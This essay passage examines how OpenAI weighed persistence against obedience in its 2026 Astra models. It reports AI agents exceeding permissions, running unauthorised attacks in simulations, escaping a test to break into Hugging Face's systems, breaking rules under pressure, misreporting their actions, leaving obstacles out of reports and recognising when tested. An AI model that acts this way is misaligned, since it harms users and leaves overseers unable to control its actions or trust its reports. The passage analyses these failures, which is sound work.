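OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models show how a developer weighs persistence against obedience. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the first of these models, OpenAI presented it as a model customers could delegate tasks to with more confidence. As evidence, OpenAI cited its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in the product, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

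Another test gave the opposite ranking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 and 6.3 percent of runs, for a version tested before release with some of OpenAI's protections switched off. A developer that selects models by their score on one test of obedience may therefore get a model that obeys only in that test.

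OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced at the end of September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

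Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the rejected model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete, which is an improvement customers would value. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. This suggests that training a model to be more persistent can make it worse at respecting the conditions its user set.

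An experiment with older models found a similar conflict. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, gave agents tasks that they could complete efficiently only by breaking a rule, such as an urgent journey with no air travel allowed. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's score for keeping to the rules fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Jiang and colleagues also criticise the many tests that count only whether an agent reached its goal, because these reward ignoring a rule that gets in the way. A developer that trained its models to do well on such tests would select for persistence alone.

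OpenAI's decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes reject a more persistent model, but it doesn't show that customers forced the choice. OpenAI was under scrutiny because its agents had escaped from a test that summer and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It may have worried about regulators or another accident as much as about sales. The rejection was also less final than the firm closures Alchian described, since OpenAI kept refining the underlying model.

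Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as part of a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results in such tests less reassuring.

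A customer can see whether a spreadsheet is finished and what it cost, but can't easily see that the model ran into a problem and didn't mention it. Overdraft fees are similarly hard for a new bank customer to see. Competition for customers will therefore do more to get spreadsheets finished than to get problems reported, unless developers or outside testers look for the omissions and publish what they find.
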